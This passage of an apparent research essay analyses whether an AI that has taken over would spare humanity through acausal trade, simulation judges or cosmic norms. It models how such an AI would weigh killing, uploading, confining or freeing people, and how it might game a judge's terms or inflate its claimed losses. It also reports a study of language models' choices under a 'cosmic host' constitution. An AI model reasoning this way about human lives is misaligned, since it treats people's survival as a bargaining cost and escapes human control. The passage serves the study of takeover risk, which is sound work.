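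Christiano thinks ECL is enough to make an agent care "a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Human survival matters a lot to humans. Other evolved species might well sympathise, since most presumably had offspring to protect and disasters to fear, and some may have come close to losing control of an AI. On this view, civilisations that came through safely would each care slightly about those that did not. An AI could infer this from how evolution works, without knowing anything about those species.

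Soares replied that ECL had seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he tried to look at it closely. Even for someone who accepts it, how much agents cooperate depends on how alike they are. An AI that has just overthrown its makers may have more in common with other AIs that did the same than with any evolved civilisation, and it would then give more weight to what those AIs want. But Christiano doesn't need a large effect, because he thinks the AI would lose so little by sparing humans.

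Soares had a different objection to relying on kind aliens. If they want to rescue us, he asked, why wouldn't they simulate Earth's history for themselves and recover our minds from that? They wouldn't have to deal with the AI at all. Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory lies behind much of this debate, replied that a recovered mind is good enough only if physical continuity has no place in our values or the aliens'. If it does matter that the same living body carries on, then a reconstruction on the far side of the universe hasn't saved anybody. Aliens who think so have a reason to pay the AI to keep people physically alive. (Whether a restored scan is the same person is a separate dispute, and the AI has to care only about what the buyers believe.)

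Wei Dai's reply also affects which distant traders the AI should expect. A civilisation that is happy with copies can make its own, so it has less reason to trade for them. Those still willing to trade will tend to want something they cannot get at home, such as the bodily survival of the people on Earth. But a civilisation that would accept copies might be unable to pick out our history from all the possible histories it would have to simulate. Or it might want the people here to go on having good lives here, in which case uploads running on Earth could satisfy it. Still, distant traders seem more likely than visiting aliens to reward the AI for preserving living people.

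### Cosmic norms

If the most powerful beings in existence have settled on common rules, the AI could follow those instead of trying to predict individual judges, and hope to be in good standing with everyone. Bostrom considers this possibility in his work on the cosmic host, his term for such beings. He thinks the host might care about places it cannot reach because it is benevolent towards the individuals who live there. Alternatively, one member of the host may want somebody to behave in a certain way because a second member is predicting that behaviour and will respond to it. In either case, the host could use acausal trade to influence what happens there.

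Bostrom also gives reasons why the host might agree on rules. Advanced civilisations might develop along similar lines and reach similar values, or they might coordinate by modelling one another's choices. He allows that they might instead be in conflict or have unrelated goals.

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) guesses at what the rules would be. Under them, we should not harm or disrespect anything nearby that the host is likely to care about. We should cooperate where everybody can gain, and help uphold the host's rules. We should secure resources and later put them under the control of those rules. We should also be modest and willing to learn, without insisting too much on having our own way.

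Bostrom never says that the host wants humans kept. The first guess protects humans only if they are among the things the host cares about, which is what the AI needs to find out. In the 2024 manuscript, Bostrom leaves this open, saying that if the host cares about the humans, animals and simpler AIs that exist before superintelligence, then even a few decades' delay could matter to it. He is more definite that the host may want us to build a superintelligence, preferably a cooperative one, and warns that an exclusive focus on human welfare may be objectionable. An AI could take all of this seriously and still conclude that the Earth's matter belongs in the common pool.

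The earlier paper offers more hope for the weak. Bostrom notes that powerful groups sometimes adopt rules that protect everyone else, perhaps because one faction needs wider support or because some members are compassionate. He suggests that a cosmic welfare rule might give humans a small budget of influence. He thinks that a future with some concern for the vulnerable would be much less bleak than one without it, and that cooperating with the "great unknown" is a good reason to rescue a bumblebee that has strayed into your house. These are good reasons to hope that the rules protect humans, but weak evidence that they do. He also writes that we may want our AI to cherish its parents and look after us in our old age, and that a little might go a long way, but he doesn't attribute this wish to the host.

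Even if humans count, the guesses give the AI little guidance on the form in which it should keep them. A rule against harm favours leaving people alive, and a rule against disrespect is a reason not to cage them, but it is hard to infer much more from one sentence. The 2024 manuscript adds that the host may examine how an agent reached its decision as well as the decision itself, and that a hard maximising attitude might itself be a fault. An AI that looked for the least it had to preserve might therefore be judged badly for its reasoning.

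*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, a 2026 follow-up to the essay that questioned Bostrom's assumptions, offers some evidence about how present-day AI systems treat these norms. It tested whether a written set of principles could persuade language models to take the cosmic host seriously. It began with 37 principles based on an early version of the ones Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Six simulated delegates then proposed changes to each principle. According to the project page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-ethical and Kyoto School philosophy, and the sixth represented the host. Language models merged the results into two documents, one with a 10% credence in the host's existence and one with a 90% credence.

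Models from several companies then read one of these documents, or none, and responded to 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each, they had to choose whether to put human welfare first, put reducing suffering first or follow the host's presumed wishes. Most models completed the set three times.

Without a document, Google's Gemini 3 Pro picked the host's option 18% of the time. Two versions of Claude Opus did so between 3% and 7% of the time, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 between 0% and 11%. The Claude models tended to favour human welfare, and the GPT models reducing suffering. The 90% document raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, and the 10% document lowered it by 15. Claude Opus 4.6's figure changed by only three points, and GPT-5.1 chose the host's option less often than before.

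The 90% document also made all three Claude models less likely to put human welfare first:

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 points | +15 points | +4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 points | +5 points | +10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 points | 0 points | +3 points |

A third document left out aliens and simulations and kept only the abstract advice to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents. It moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, more than the cosmic version did. Gemini may have been responding to the decision theory rather than to the aliens and simulations. But the third document also lacked a rule, present in the 90% version, that preventing severe suffering comes before everything else. That rule had a visible effect in one dilemma about a machine whose operation involved the suffering of trillions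 of simulated beings. Several models chose the host's option without a document, but switched to preventing the suffering after reading the document that favoured the host.

The samples are small. Thirty dilemmas run three times make 90 answers, so Opus 4.6's three points are about three answers and Gemini's 17 are about fifteen. Language models wrote the dilemmas and most of the documents, and choosing an option in a story is very different from running a planet. The study also can't establish what a host would want. It does show that taking the host more seriously doesn't necessarily make an AI more protective of humans, but that possibility was built into the design, because the host's wishes and human welfare are separate options in every dilemma.

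### Judges who want something else

Soares doubts whether simulators would reward kindness to humans, and the doubt becomes more pressing when one lists what else they might want. They might be looking for the best design for a Dyson swarm, or trying out opponents for a video game. A more powerful AI might be searching for the most efficient way to get rid of humanity. The test might even be of people rather than the AI. Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could plausibly be descendants of today's AIs, who might care how people treat their younger relatives.

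Most of these possibilities turn out to matter less than they seem to. Let $a$ be the probability that the AI faces a judge who rewards it for sparing humans, and $r$ the reward. Let $b$ be the probability of a judge who rewards it for killing them, and $s$ that reward. If it loses $c$ by sparing them, it should do so when

$$a\,r > b\,s + c$$

A judge who only wants good video game opponents doesn't affect this expression unless killing people makes for a better opponent. A judge of Dyson swarms would deduct a little for the gap that lets sunlight through to the Earth, which adds slightly to $c$. Each additional purpose that the AI can imagine makes $a$ smaller by taking some probability away from friendly judges. Friendly judges can make up for this by offering more, if they have the resources. They have a serious problem only if $b\,s$ is about as large as $a\,r$.

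Matolcsi, who thinks Earth's own descendants are the likeliest simulators, argues that the probability that the simulators are friendly is at least as high as the probability that humans, rather than a misaligned AI, end up with the universe. This is little reassurance if alignment usually fails, because most simulators of Earth could then be misaligned AIs. But those AIs have no obvious reason to reward another AI for killing people who are already in its power. Bostrom describes a near exception, in which most of the host consists of AIs that escaped their makers' control and all happen to share a goal. They might prefer new AIs to escape as well, but once a new AI has won, they gain almost nothing from the deaths of the people who lost.

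Cruel judges are harder to dismiss. A civilisation that enjoys suffering can usually make its own victims, so it has little reason to pay for people on Earth. But Wei Dai pointed out that there could be aliens with a frightening morality who want something done to our bodies or minds in particular. The danger is greatest with stored scans, because a buyer could copy them any number of times and run the copies wherever it liked. A paperclip maximiser that had been paid would have no reason to object. It could sell the same scans that a charitable alien would use to bring people back to a cruel one that offered more.

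This problem is worse because so little is at stake for the AI. Christiano observes that even a tiny preference about humanity would outweigh what the AI could gain from the extra resources, whether it wants people to survive or to die. A tiny reward from outside would have the same effect. There is some reason to think that rewards for sparing humanity would be larger than rewards for killing it, since every evolved species has a motive to want its own kind spared and few have a motive to want another kind dead. This argument relies on how evolution usually goes, and nobody has checked it against any species but ours.

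Judges who want to change humans may be more common than judges who want to hurt them. Soares draws a comparison with people who decide to preserve the environment, who might well alter it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit human tastes. An AI that cared a little about something like humans could similarly end up with a facsimile of us, which he counts as killing us. A judge might reward the same outcome. Matolcsi would reward improvements only if the inhabitants didn't mind them, but a judge who cared about suffering more than freedom might drop that condition and prefer people who were incapable of pain. The GPT models' answers to the 30 dilemmas are a faint hint that judges might have such preferences, if future judges' minds descend from systems like those.

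A judge can also be too scrupulous to make a deal. Some AIs will want things that Matolcsi would consider it an atrocity to provide. He would look for a substitute, so an AI devoted to hunting foxes might get thirty planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones, but he accepts that some AIs will allow no compromise. He also describes an AI that is constantly miserable but doesn't want to be turned off. It could reason that judges kind enough to reward mercy would never have created something like itself, even in a simulation. It would then conclude that it was in base reality and could safely kill everyone. Matolcsi has no solution to this and wouldn't want one that required creating such AIs, because he thinks it is more important never to create a being that will not eventually be grateful for its existence.

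## How the cheapest acceptable conduct would be chosen

An AI that knew what it would lose by each form of survival, and what a judge would pay for each, could choose between them with a short calculation. None of the writers in this debate sets that calculation out, so the model below is only an illustration. It starts with a single kind of judge, a simulator. Let $p$ now stand for the AI's probability that such a judge is watching and will pay, $r(x)$ for the payment it earns by keeping humans in form $x$, and $c(x)$ for what it loses by doing so in base reality. The AI picks the form that maximises

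$$p\,r(x) - (1-p)\,c(x)$$

A simulated planet makes no real paperclips, so the loss counts only if the AI is in base reality. Keeping nobody brings no gain or loss, so the AI will keep humans only if the expression is positive for at least one form of preservation.

For free survival ($F$) to beat uploads ($U$), the AI needs

$$p\,[r(F) - r(U)] > (1-p)\,[c(F) - c(U)]$$

Only the differences between the judge's rewards matter here. A judge could offer a very large reward for keeping people free and still end up with uploads, if he offered nearly as much for uploading them.

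The schedule in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* offers ten planets for free survival and two for uploads, a gap of eight. If the AI is as likely to be judged as not, the probabilities cancel, and it compares those eight planets with the extra planets it would give up by choosing free survival. If it would give up one planet to spare the Earth and none for uploads, it would choose free survival, and would do so at any probability of being judged above one in nine.

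The answer changes if sparing the Earth delays the AI's expansion. At the rate of three galaxies a year, and assuming 100 billion planets per galaxy, it loses about 9,500 planets every second. Eight planets make up for 0.8 milliseconds. If free survival holds the AI up for any longer than that, compared with uploads, then uploads win. (Counting planets also flatters the offer, because nearly all of a galaxy's ordinary matter is in its stars and gas.)

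Uploads come out best in that comparison, but they wouldn't be safe either, because scanning people also takes time. At even odds, two planets make up for a delay of only a fifth of a millisecond, so an AI that had to interrupt its work for an hour to scan people would do better to keep nobody.

### Paying for the delay

Matolcsi's remedy is to promise the AI significantly more than it expects to lose by the delay. Greenblatt agreed that ten planets was the wrong offer, and guessed that a civilisation would get decent results by spending about one ten-millionth of its resources in total.

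How much more is "significantly more"? Suppose that letting people survive free delays the AI by a year, which loses it 3 galaxies, and that uploading them delays it by two weeks, which loses it about 0.12. Suppose also that the judge always rewards the AI five times as much for free people as for uploads, which is Matolcsi's ratio. At even odds, the AI's expected gains, in galaxies, are as follows.

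| Payment for free survival | Payment for uploads | Gain from free survival | Gain from uploads | What the AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 planets | 2 planets | −1.5 | −0.06 | Nobody |
| 3.2 galaxies | 0.64 galaxies | 0.10 | 0.26 | Uploads |
| 4 galaxies | 0.8 galaxies | 0.50 | 0.34 | Free people |
| 5 galaxies | 1 galaxy | 1.00 | 0.44 | Free people |

In the second row, the judge offers more than the AI would lose by sparing the Earth, but the AI still uploads everyone. Because he also rewards uploading, he has to offer more than about 3.6 galaxies to get the AI to leave people free. If he offered nothing for uploads, anything over three galaxies would be enough. But removing that reward would be risky, because an AI too impatient to accept the full deal would then have no reason to preserve anyone.

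The judge could instead reward each form in proportion to what the AI loses by it, say at twice the loss. An AI that puts its chance of being judged above one in three would then expect to gain from every form, and to gain most from the form with the largest loss. This could help people who want to keep the Earth, but it would also give the AI a reason to inflate its losses, as a builder who charges his costs plus a percentage has a reason to run up the bill. The AI could, for example, take ten years to move its factories to Mars when it needed less. The simulators would have to work out for themselves how much delay was necessary. They could probably do so, since they have far more computing power than the AI and can inspect its plans.

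The AI also has to guess at $r(x)$, and it can profit from its own uncertainty. Take the row with four galaxies for free people and 0.8 for uploads, and add a comfortable reserve that delays the AI by only a month, or a quarter of a galaxy. The AI isn't sure whether the judge will count the reserve as free survival. If he doesn't, assume he pays the same as he would for uploads. Let $a$ be the probability that he accepts it. The reserve beats real freedom when

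$$0.5\,(0.8 + 3.2a) - 0.5 \times 0.25 > 0.5$$

which holds for any $a$ above about 14%. So the AI would move people into the reserve even if it thought the judge would probably object. A judge who cares about the difference has to state it clearly in advance, or pay much less for whatever looks like an attempt to get round it.

### More than one judge

With several judges, the AI adds up what it expects from all of them:

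$$\sum_j p_j\,r_j(x) - b\,c(x)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that judge $j$ exists and will reward the AI, and $b$ is the probability that the AI is in base reality. Aliens and distant traders reward the AI in base reality, so it bears the loss whether or not they turn up.

These forms can be combined. An AI that has already decided to let people live on Earth can also scan them over the following decades, after its industry has moved into space. Scanning then delays nothing, and the main remaining burden is storage. The full archive described earlier would have a mass of about $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ kilograms, compared with $2 \times 10^{30}$ for the Sun. If an alien buyer would give one star like the Sun for the archive, and the AI values matter by its mass, storing the archive is worthwhile as long as the chance of meeting that buyer is better than about one in six trillion, so the AI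 would keep the scans almost regardless of what it thought about aliens.

A judge who disliked the scanning could change this. Matolcsi would reward an AI for giving a simulated afterlife to people who agree to it, so he would presumably object to one that copied everyone's mind without asking, though he names no penalty. Suppose he deducted one planet out of his ten. At even odds the AI would expect to lose half a planet, and if that planet had the mass of the Earth, a one-in-670,000 chance of selling the archive for a star would outweigh that loss. The deduction would have to be a large part of the reward to make a difference. Asking permission would be simpler. Some people would agree, and their scans might satisfy a buyer who only wanted a sample.

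The number of people kept alive matters less to the AI than how they live. Keeping even one village alive outdoors means keeping the whole planet's air and climate fit for humans, which delays the AI about as much as keeping eight billion people would. Matolcsi's reduced reward of two planets for leaving only some free population alive is a poor deal for an AI that has finished taking over, because killing the rest would save it almost nothing and lose it most of the full reward.

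### What the judges can afford

So far the judges have been able to pay whatever they liked. Soares proposed a test for whether they could, in the comments on Matolcsi's post. Suppose humanity survives in one part in $X$ of reality and offers one part in $Y$ of its universe to AIs that spare people elsewhere. The offer is worth making only if

$$\frac{1}{X\,Y} > \text{the share of a universe the AI loses by preserving people}$$

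Soares accepted this as far as it goes, but thought that $X$ and $Y$ were probably such that the offer would have little effect.

We can use the test to find which forms of survival the judges can obtain. Matolcsi guesses that people would give one part in ten million, which we can convert into a length of delay using Ord's rate.

| Share of reality in which humanity succeeds | Delay the offer would cover | What it might buy |
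|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 55 years | Free survival |
| One in a thousand | 200 days | Free survival, if the AI can move its industry off Earth in time; otherwise shelters |
| One in a million | 5 hours | Scans or uploads, perhaps of only some people |
| One in ten billion | Less than 2 seconds | Simulated humans made from scratch, if the judges want them |

These are the most the AI could accept, before the judges add anything to make one form more attractive than another. The first two rows still leave plenty of room for error, and the argument is about whether the correct answer is much further down the table.

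Soares thinks it may. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events among particles split history into branches that all exist, each with a certain weight. When someone gives humanity a 20% chance of success, the number may only express our ignorance about whether alignment is so easy that nearly all branches starting from today succeed or so hard that nearly none do, rather than the share of branches that succeed. Soares suspects that the result is "grossly overdetermined", meaning that it would take many unlikely accidents to change it.

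If humanity is 75 coin-flip accidents away from success, the branches in which all 75 go the right way have a combined weight of

$$2^{-75} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-23}$$

The number of stars within reach is between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$, so survivors who gave away everything they had could offer the AI the equivalent of between a few hundredths of a star and about three stars, or about five microseconds of delay. Soares later explained that he chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which the survivors can no longer offer the equivalent of one star, and that he hadn't meant it as an estimate of our chances.

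He also saw a difficulty in looking for survivors in branches that split from ours earlier. People in branches that split at the last minute would care about us as versions of themselves, but if we are dead, nearly all of them are dead too. Branches that split a few generations ago may have more survivors, with different people and better luck. But those survivors would have a huge number of other doomed populations to rescue and no special reason to start with us.

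Matolcsi answered that the payers don't have to be people alive today. They could belong to a civilisation that diverged from ours 200 years ago, as long as it is similar enough that his proposal is evidence that someone there would think of one like it. Counting branches that split off that early adds more failed ones to look after, but also more successful ones to share the work, and only the ratio between them matters. He also doubted that 75 accidents would be needed, even over five years. A war over Taiwan might stop production of advanced chips, or the president of El Salvador might be persuaded to legalise experiments with designer babies, and either could affect whether humanity solves alignment.

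Greenblatt turned Soares's own career into a calculation. Suppose Soares is 35 and his existence lowers the probability of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. If his influence were much smaller than that, he should perhaps be doing something else. Whether he or some other child was born depended on roughly one quantum accident 35 years ago, so a single accident can change the odds by one in ten billion, which is vastly more than $2^{-75}$. Over ten years the accidents would have to be smaller, such as a change in the weather that spares him an illness and gives him one more week of work in a career of 20 years:

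$$\frac{1}{52 \times 20} \times 10^{-10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

That is still one in ten trillion, against less than one in $10^{22}$.

Soares replied that he had mainly been describing people who can already hear the self-replicating factories coming. He thought 75 accidents would very likely be enough starting from 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. His best guess was that they wouldn't be enough starting from today, though he hadn't worked it out in detail. Matolcsi suggested several times that someone who believes the outcome is so overdetermined should give up on AI safety and buy malaria bed nets. Soares rejected this. An outcome can be physically settled while we remain unsure what it is, and that uncertainty is a reason to keep working.

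Greenblatt's calculation is a good answer to the figure of 75 but much weaker as reassurance. His figure of one in ten billion is the last row of the table, where humanity's friends can compensate the AI for less than two seconds of delay. He acknowledged that such odds would be "rough from a trade perspective". But his figure is a lower bound based on the effect of one person, and the true share could be far higher. Humanity's friends can offer enough to keep people alive if many small accidents could each have made a real difference, but they may not have enough to preserve anyone if success depended on a fact about computer science that is the same in every branch.

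Soares's second objection about the budget was that the survivors would be unable to tell the civilisations that had really fallen from the much larger number that merely could have, and would waste most of their payments on AIs that had never existed. He eventually withdrew it because Matolcsi persuaded him that the AIs should accept the offers anyway, as long as none of them can tell whether it is one of the real ones, since AIs as a group then end up with more. Another reader, dxu, still thought the original objection was right. Soares granted that fooling a superintelligence about where it is may be hard in practice, but said this mattered little if aliens could simply buy the people openly.

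### Stretching a small budget

The resources might come from other evolved species as well as humanity. Greenblatt put the share of reality controlled by evolved species at a conservative 1%, and supposed that they would spend a millionth of their resources on saving others. That gives one part in a hundred million, the same as the top row of the table. Soares was willing to assume the 1% but doubted the millionth. He expected aliens to spend their resources on creatures closer to themselves.

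Greenblatt suggested that they might do it as a kind of insurance, because a species that doesn't yet know whether it can align its AI has reason to join a pool in which the successful members rescue the others. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who asks healthy people to share his cancer insurance. They might help him out of charity, but no insurer would take him. Greenblatt answered that the time to buy the policy is at age ten, before anyone starts smoking, and that a species which reasons well should honour the deal it would have made then. The insurance works only if some species in the pool succeed, and Soares thinks there is a decent chance that they all fail, because alignment may be too hard for any species that looks about as competent as ours.

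Matolcsi had other ideas for making simulators with little to offer seem able to offer more. They could include civilisations less prepared than ours, so that an AI among incompetent humans would suspect that more competent ones were running the simulation. They could simulate an Earth in a much smaller universe, where everything the AI stands to gain is tiny compared with what the simulators own. They could also interfere with the AI's thinking so that it underestimates humanity's chances, which would mean a real AI could never fully trust its own low estimate. Matolcsi was uneasy about the ethics of this last idea. Greenblatt thought that much of this would matter only for AIs with a poor theory of how to make decisions. An AI with a better theory would consider how much of reality each group of simulators controls, and a small simulated universe doesn't change that.

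The survivors might also refuse the trade. Soares guessed that one large universe is more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones, which would make rescuing a distant Earth a bad use of resources. Wei Dai pointed out that a hundred-millionth of a fortune seems trivial to us partly because extra money soon stops being useful. It wouldn't seem trivial to a future utilitarian who can do as much good with each additional planet as with the last. But the decision needn't be unanimous. Matolcsi imagines dividing the universe equally among everyone alive, so that one part in a hundred million would belong to 80 people. They would need others to join them, because humanity may fail more often than it succeeds and the AI has to gain from the trade. Still, it is easy to believe that a few thousand out of eight billion would give up their galaxies to save everyone they used to know.

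### Bargaining power and rival buyers

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on the post, arrived at a small budget without using any physics. In his example, Alice and Bob quarrel over a chocolate pie. Both know that Alice would win a fight with high probability $1-p$, where $p$ is now Bob's chance of winning. They may settle instead, with Alice getting nearly all the pie and Bob getting a share of order $p$. Bushnaq doubts that Bob can improve on this by promising to simulate Alice in the worlds where he wins, since Alice can run simulations too. He concluded that if humanity's share is enough to preserve it for a year instead of a billion years, it gets only a year. He saw no particular reason why the answer should be a year, a billion years or an hour.

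The principle seems right, but the estimates of what an AI would give up suggest that a small share would affect how people survive more than how long. An AI loses most by sparing people in the first months, while they are in the way of its industry. Once it has expanded into space, leaving them the Earth for another billion years means giving up about one planet. It would be strange for an AI to make the larger sacrifice and then kill everyone to avoid the smaller one, unless the judges had stopped rewarding it for sparing them.

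Greenblatt replied that the share only has to be quite small, and that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to stop it killing people. He thought evolved life might control half of everything, and that the deal could still work if the true figure were one in a thousand. Matolcsi agreed that he was only trying to trade part of humanity's share and had never hoped to enlarge it. This is a fair answer as long as humanity's chances aren't astronomically small, so the dispute returns to Soares's branches.

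Soares also worried about competition. An AI elsewhere may want staples and offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if ours turns its last planet into staples. In the model, such an offer increases $c(x)$. If staple-makers would give two planets of paperclips for every planet our AI hands over, and would trade for everything it has, a year's delay loses it the equivalent of six galaxies instead of three. The friendly judges would then have to double what they offer.

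Matolcsi expects Earth to be an exception to most of this competition. An AI that always wants more staples doesn't care which planet they are on, so it has no reason to offer extra for ours. Humans and their descendants would trade far more than one planet for Earth because their families live on it. Other AIs might also value particular places or things, but few of them have anything here that they want to protect. The argument is convincing about planets but weaker about the people themselves, because some aliens might want people for rituals or experiments and might offer a great deal to get them.

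Greenblatt noted that buyers of uploads wouldn't necessarily have to compete, since giving a copy to one takes nothing from another. He also estimated that running uploads reasonably would take far less than one part in $10^{25}$ of the universe, with most of the resources going to saving the person in the first place. Small budgets and competition between buyers therefore threaten living people much more than they threaten uploads. A buyer who cares about humanity but lacks the resources to make the AI delay for a month may still have enough to influence what happens to a scan that the AI made for somebody else.

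### AIs that know little or want little

The model assumes the AI can work out who its judges are and what rewards they will offer. Greenblatt warned that the AI has to accept its greatest losses during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be able to predict distant civilisations at all. Those civilisations can foresee this, and if the AI's early conduct doesn't depend on what they will do, they gain nothing by rewarding it. A clear promise made by humans before the takeover might help, since even a young AI could read it, but for real safety he thought aliens or people in other branches would have to make similar promises.

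Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, suggested that the AI could wait until it was able to run powerful simulations of its own, and then kill people if the trade turned out to be worthless. Waiting would protect it from a mistake it couldn't undo. But Greenblatt pointed out that most of what the AI loses by keeping people alive and happy would be lost before it could run those simulations, so killing them later would save it little.

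Some AIs might only want to survive or finish a limited task, not to have galaxies. Matolcsi expects a much better bargain with such an AI. He proposed offering it certain survival if it handed power to an aligned successor, a 50% chance of survival if it left people free, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them.

Suppose that leaving people free gives such an AI almost complete safety in base reality, while handing over power carries a risk $h$ that the successor fails to protect it. It should hand over when

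$$0.5\,p > (1-p)\,h$$

where $p$ is again the probability of being judged. If $h$ is 1%, the AI needs to think it only about 2% likely that it is in one of these simulations. Leaving people free instead of killing them is easier still. If their freedom adds one chance in a thousand to its risk of destruction, a probability of 0.4% is enough. The delay doesn't enter into either calculation, because an AI of this kind has no use for the galaxies that slip out of reach.

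Greenblatt objected that others could make the same offer. If an AI will give away the universe for a better chance of survival, every civilisation that can simulate it has a reason to bid for that universe, and humanity would have to compete with all of them. Matolcsi came to agree that this part of his plan would probably fail. He had already suggested that the AI might instead conquer the universe itself, simulate its own early life many times and grant every copy eternal life. He didn't know whether it would prefer that to handing over power. Even if it did, he thought it would still spare the people on Earth, since doing so would take very few resources and would improve its chances if humans were running the simulation.

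## Living humans, free on Earth or confined

Leaving people alive and free delays the AI more than any other form of survival, but it also brings the largest reward on Matolcsi's schedule of rewards. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he says he wants people to be able to have children, work on improving the Earth and carry on with "the great human project", while the AI prevents other catastrophes with as little interference as possible. The AI can do what it likes with the rest of the universe.

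Taken literally, these terms leave ordinary life much as it was. Parliaments would go on passing budgets, and universities could study nearly anything. But the AI has to step in only when something threatens the whole species, so it would not have to stop a famine or a conventional war, and cancer patients would have to wait for human doctors to find a cure. Matolcsi would give the AI a further reward for improvements that people accept, but the AI could decline it. A nuclear war is a less clear case, because it would probably leave survivors, and the AI would have to guess whether the judge wanted it prevented.

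The clause about children matters more than it seems to. A commenter on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* listed outcomes that should not count as the AI killing people, including one in which everybody lives a normal lifespan and human civilisation then ends. A judge who counted only deaths would not object to this. The AI might even prefer it, since a population without children stops being a danger within about a century.

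### Guarding against a second superintelligence

Soares thought that people who had just built one superintelligence could threaten it by building another. Humans alone might be no match for the first AI, but a second one could be. He thought the first AI would find it easier to take people apart than to make all its infrastructure safe against whatever they built next. He also thought killing them would be much easier than monitoring billions of clever people trying to evade the monitors.

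An AI that accepted this argument but wanted to be rewarded for letting humans live freely would have to close the AI laboratories and control the supply of advanced chips. An uploaded person who can copy herself and run a thousand times faster is also a rival, so the AI would have to supervise research on uploading, as well as attempts to breed or engineer much cleverer children. A colony on a distant moon could hide a laboratory. How much else people lose depends on how well the AI can watch them. It would have to ban computers unless it could tell what they were doing, for example by inspecting every chip.

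Another commenter on Soares's post thought that the AI could watch people closely by assigning several superintelligent police to each person, and that maintaining them would take few resources compared with what the person needs to live. The same machines could look after people and run the local infrastructure. They would be copies of equipment that the AI's civilisation used everywhere, so the AI wouldn't have to invent anything. Soares had mentioned, as an outcome he considered unlikely, a humanity confined to the solar system and held forever at a low level of technology. The commenter replied that the AI would need few resources to avoid both restrictions, and that people would instead end up with a small share of the resources.

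Guarding every living human would take little of the Sun's energy. If each of eight billion people had ten guards, and each guard used a kilowatt (fifty times what a human brain uses), the guards would use $8 \times 10^{13}$ watts in total, or about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ of the Sun's output. If all the guards were on Earth, their waste heat would warm it by about 0.05 degrees.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what humanity might get from AIs that value it only slightly, similarly treats guarding as a small deduction from humanity's own share of resources. It adds that such AIs would have no use for human labour. A farmer makes hens miserable as a side effect of getting eggs, but the AIs would want nothing from people that required treating them badly. People could then live very well on their share, but they couldn't grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge,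 because they wouldn't have enough matter and energy.

The energy used by free people may matter less to the AI than the risk that they will escape its control and take everything from it. By Ord's rate, a year's delay loses the AI one part in five billion of its reachable resources, so a one-in-five-billion chance of losing them all is just as bad. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being "seriously inconvenienced by humanity". If the inconvenience were total defeat, the upper limit of one in a billion would be as bad for the AI as the certain loss of about 18 galaxies. The four galaxies that the judge offered for free survival in the earlier example would be far too few to make up for that risk.

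The AI could reduce the risk by adding guards, and presumably would, since each one uses so few resources. But it can't run an experiment to learn whether the remaining risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion. It has to estimate the risk by reasoning, and if it can't conclude that the risk is low enough, it will want fewer people with simpler tools in a smaller place. Soares's argument therefore still counts against leaving humans free, even if guards use as few resources as the commenter says.

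The threat should shrink with time. A rival is most dangerous in the first few years, when the AI's industry is still on one or two planets. Once probes have left in every direction at close to the speed of light, nothing built later on Earth can overtake them. One participant in a related discussion worried that over something like $10^{36}$ years a genius might work out in his head how to build an AI and find a place to run it that the guards had overlooked. That might threaten the AI around the Sun, but most of what it owned would be far out of reach. A judge who wanted people to be free could ask for restrictions that loosen as the AI becomes more secure. Matolcsi's terms don't include this, and an AI that had written a billion-year ban into its own code might never revisit it.

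### How free survival turns into confinement

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt warns that an AI with only an extremely small motive to keep people alive might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere. He suggests in the comments that the AI could expand its industry at full speed until it was big enough to build the shelters, pause if necessary while people moved in, and then resume.

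Industrial heat would make the Earth's surface unlivable long before it boiled the oceans away, so the shelters have to be ready early in the expansion, when the AI has the least capacity to spare. Boiling the oceans away takes about $4 \times 10^{27}$ joules. An industry that gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun would need roughly a thousand years to supply that, even if none of it escaped into space.

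At ten square metres each, eight billion people would need a floor area about the size of Austria. Housing them all within a month would mean moving 270 million people a day, around twenty times as many as the world's airlines carry. The AI could shorten the journeys by building near cities, but many people would refuse to leave home, and it would have to take them by force or leave them to the heat. A shelter built on this schedule would probably be crowded and grim at first. Conditions might improve later, because a patient AI could easily spare humans a star, which could support habitats with far more room than the Earth.

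Many arrangements are possible between the shelter and the open planet. The AI could put its factories in the Sahara and Antarctica and leave the other land alone. It could keep people in domed cities with their own elected councils, or clear one continent and fence off the rest. All of these restrict people more than a ban on building AIs does, but it is hard to say at which point people stop being free.

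One way to compare a free Earth with confinement is to ask how long people would survive if the AI stopped maintaining its systems. In a sealed shelter, they might have days or weeks before the air or water ran out. On an Earth inside a Dyson swarm, they would last until drifting collectors blocked too much sunlight. On an Earth with nothing around the Sun, they could live indefinitely. This measure captures some of what people mean by freedom, because an elected council has little power if someone else controls the air. It leaves out other things, such as whether guards read everyone's letters, so an Earth with ten guards per person might feel less free than a well-run habitat with none.

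The AI could also shelter people for thirty years while it used the Earth's surface for industry, then cool the planet, let the oceans rain back down, restock the land from stored plant and animal genomes, and move people back. A judge who looked only at the final result might see a free population on a green Earth and give the AI its full reward. Matolcsi's terms are stricter, since he wants the AI to leave people alone from the start. But a distant trader who could predict only the broad outline of events might never learn about the thirty years in shelter.

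### How few people would count as humanity

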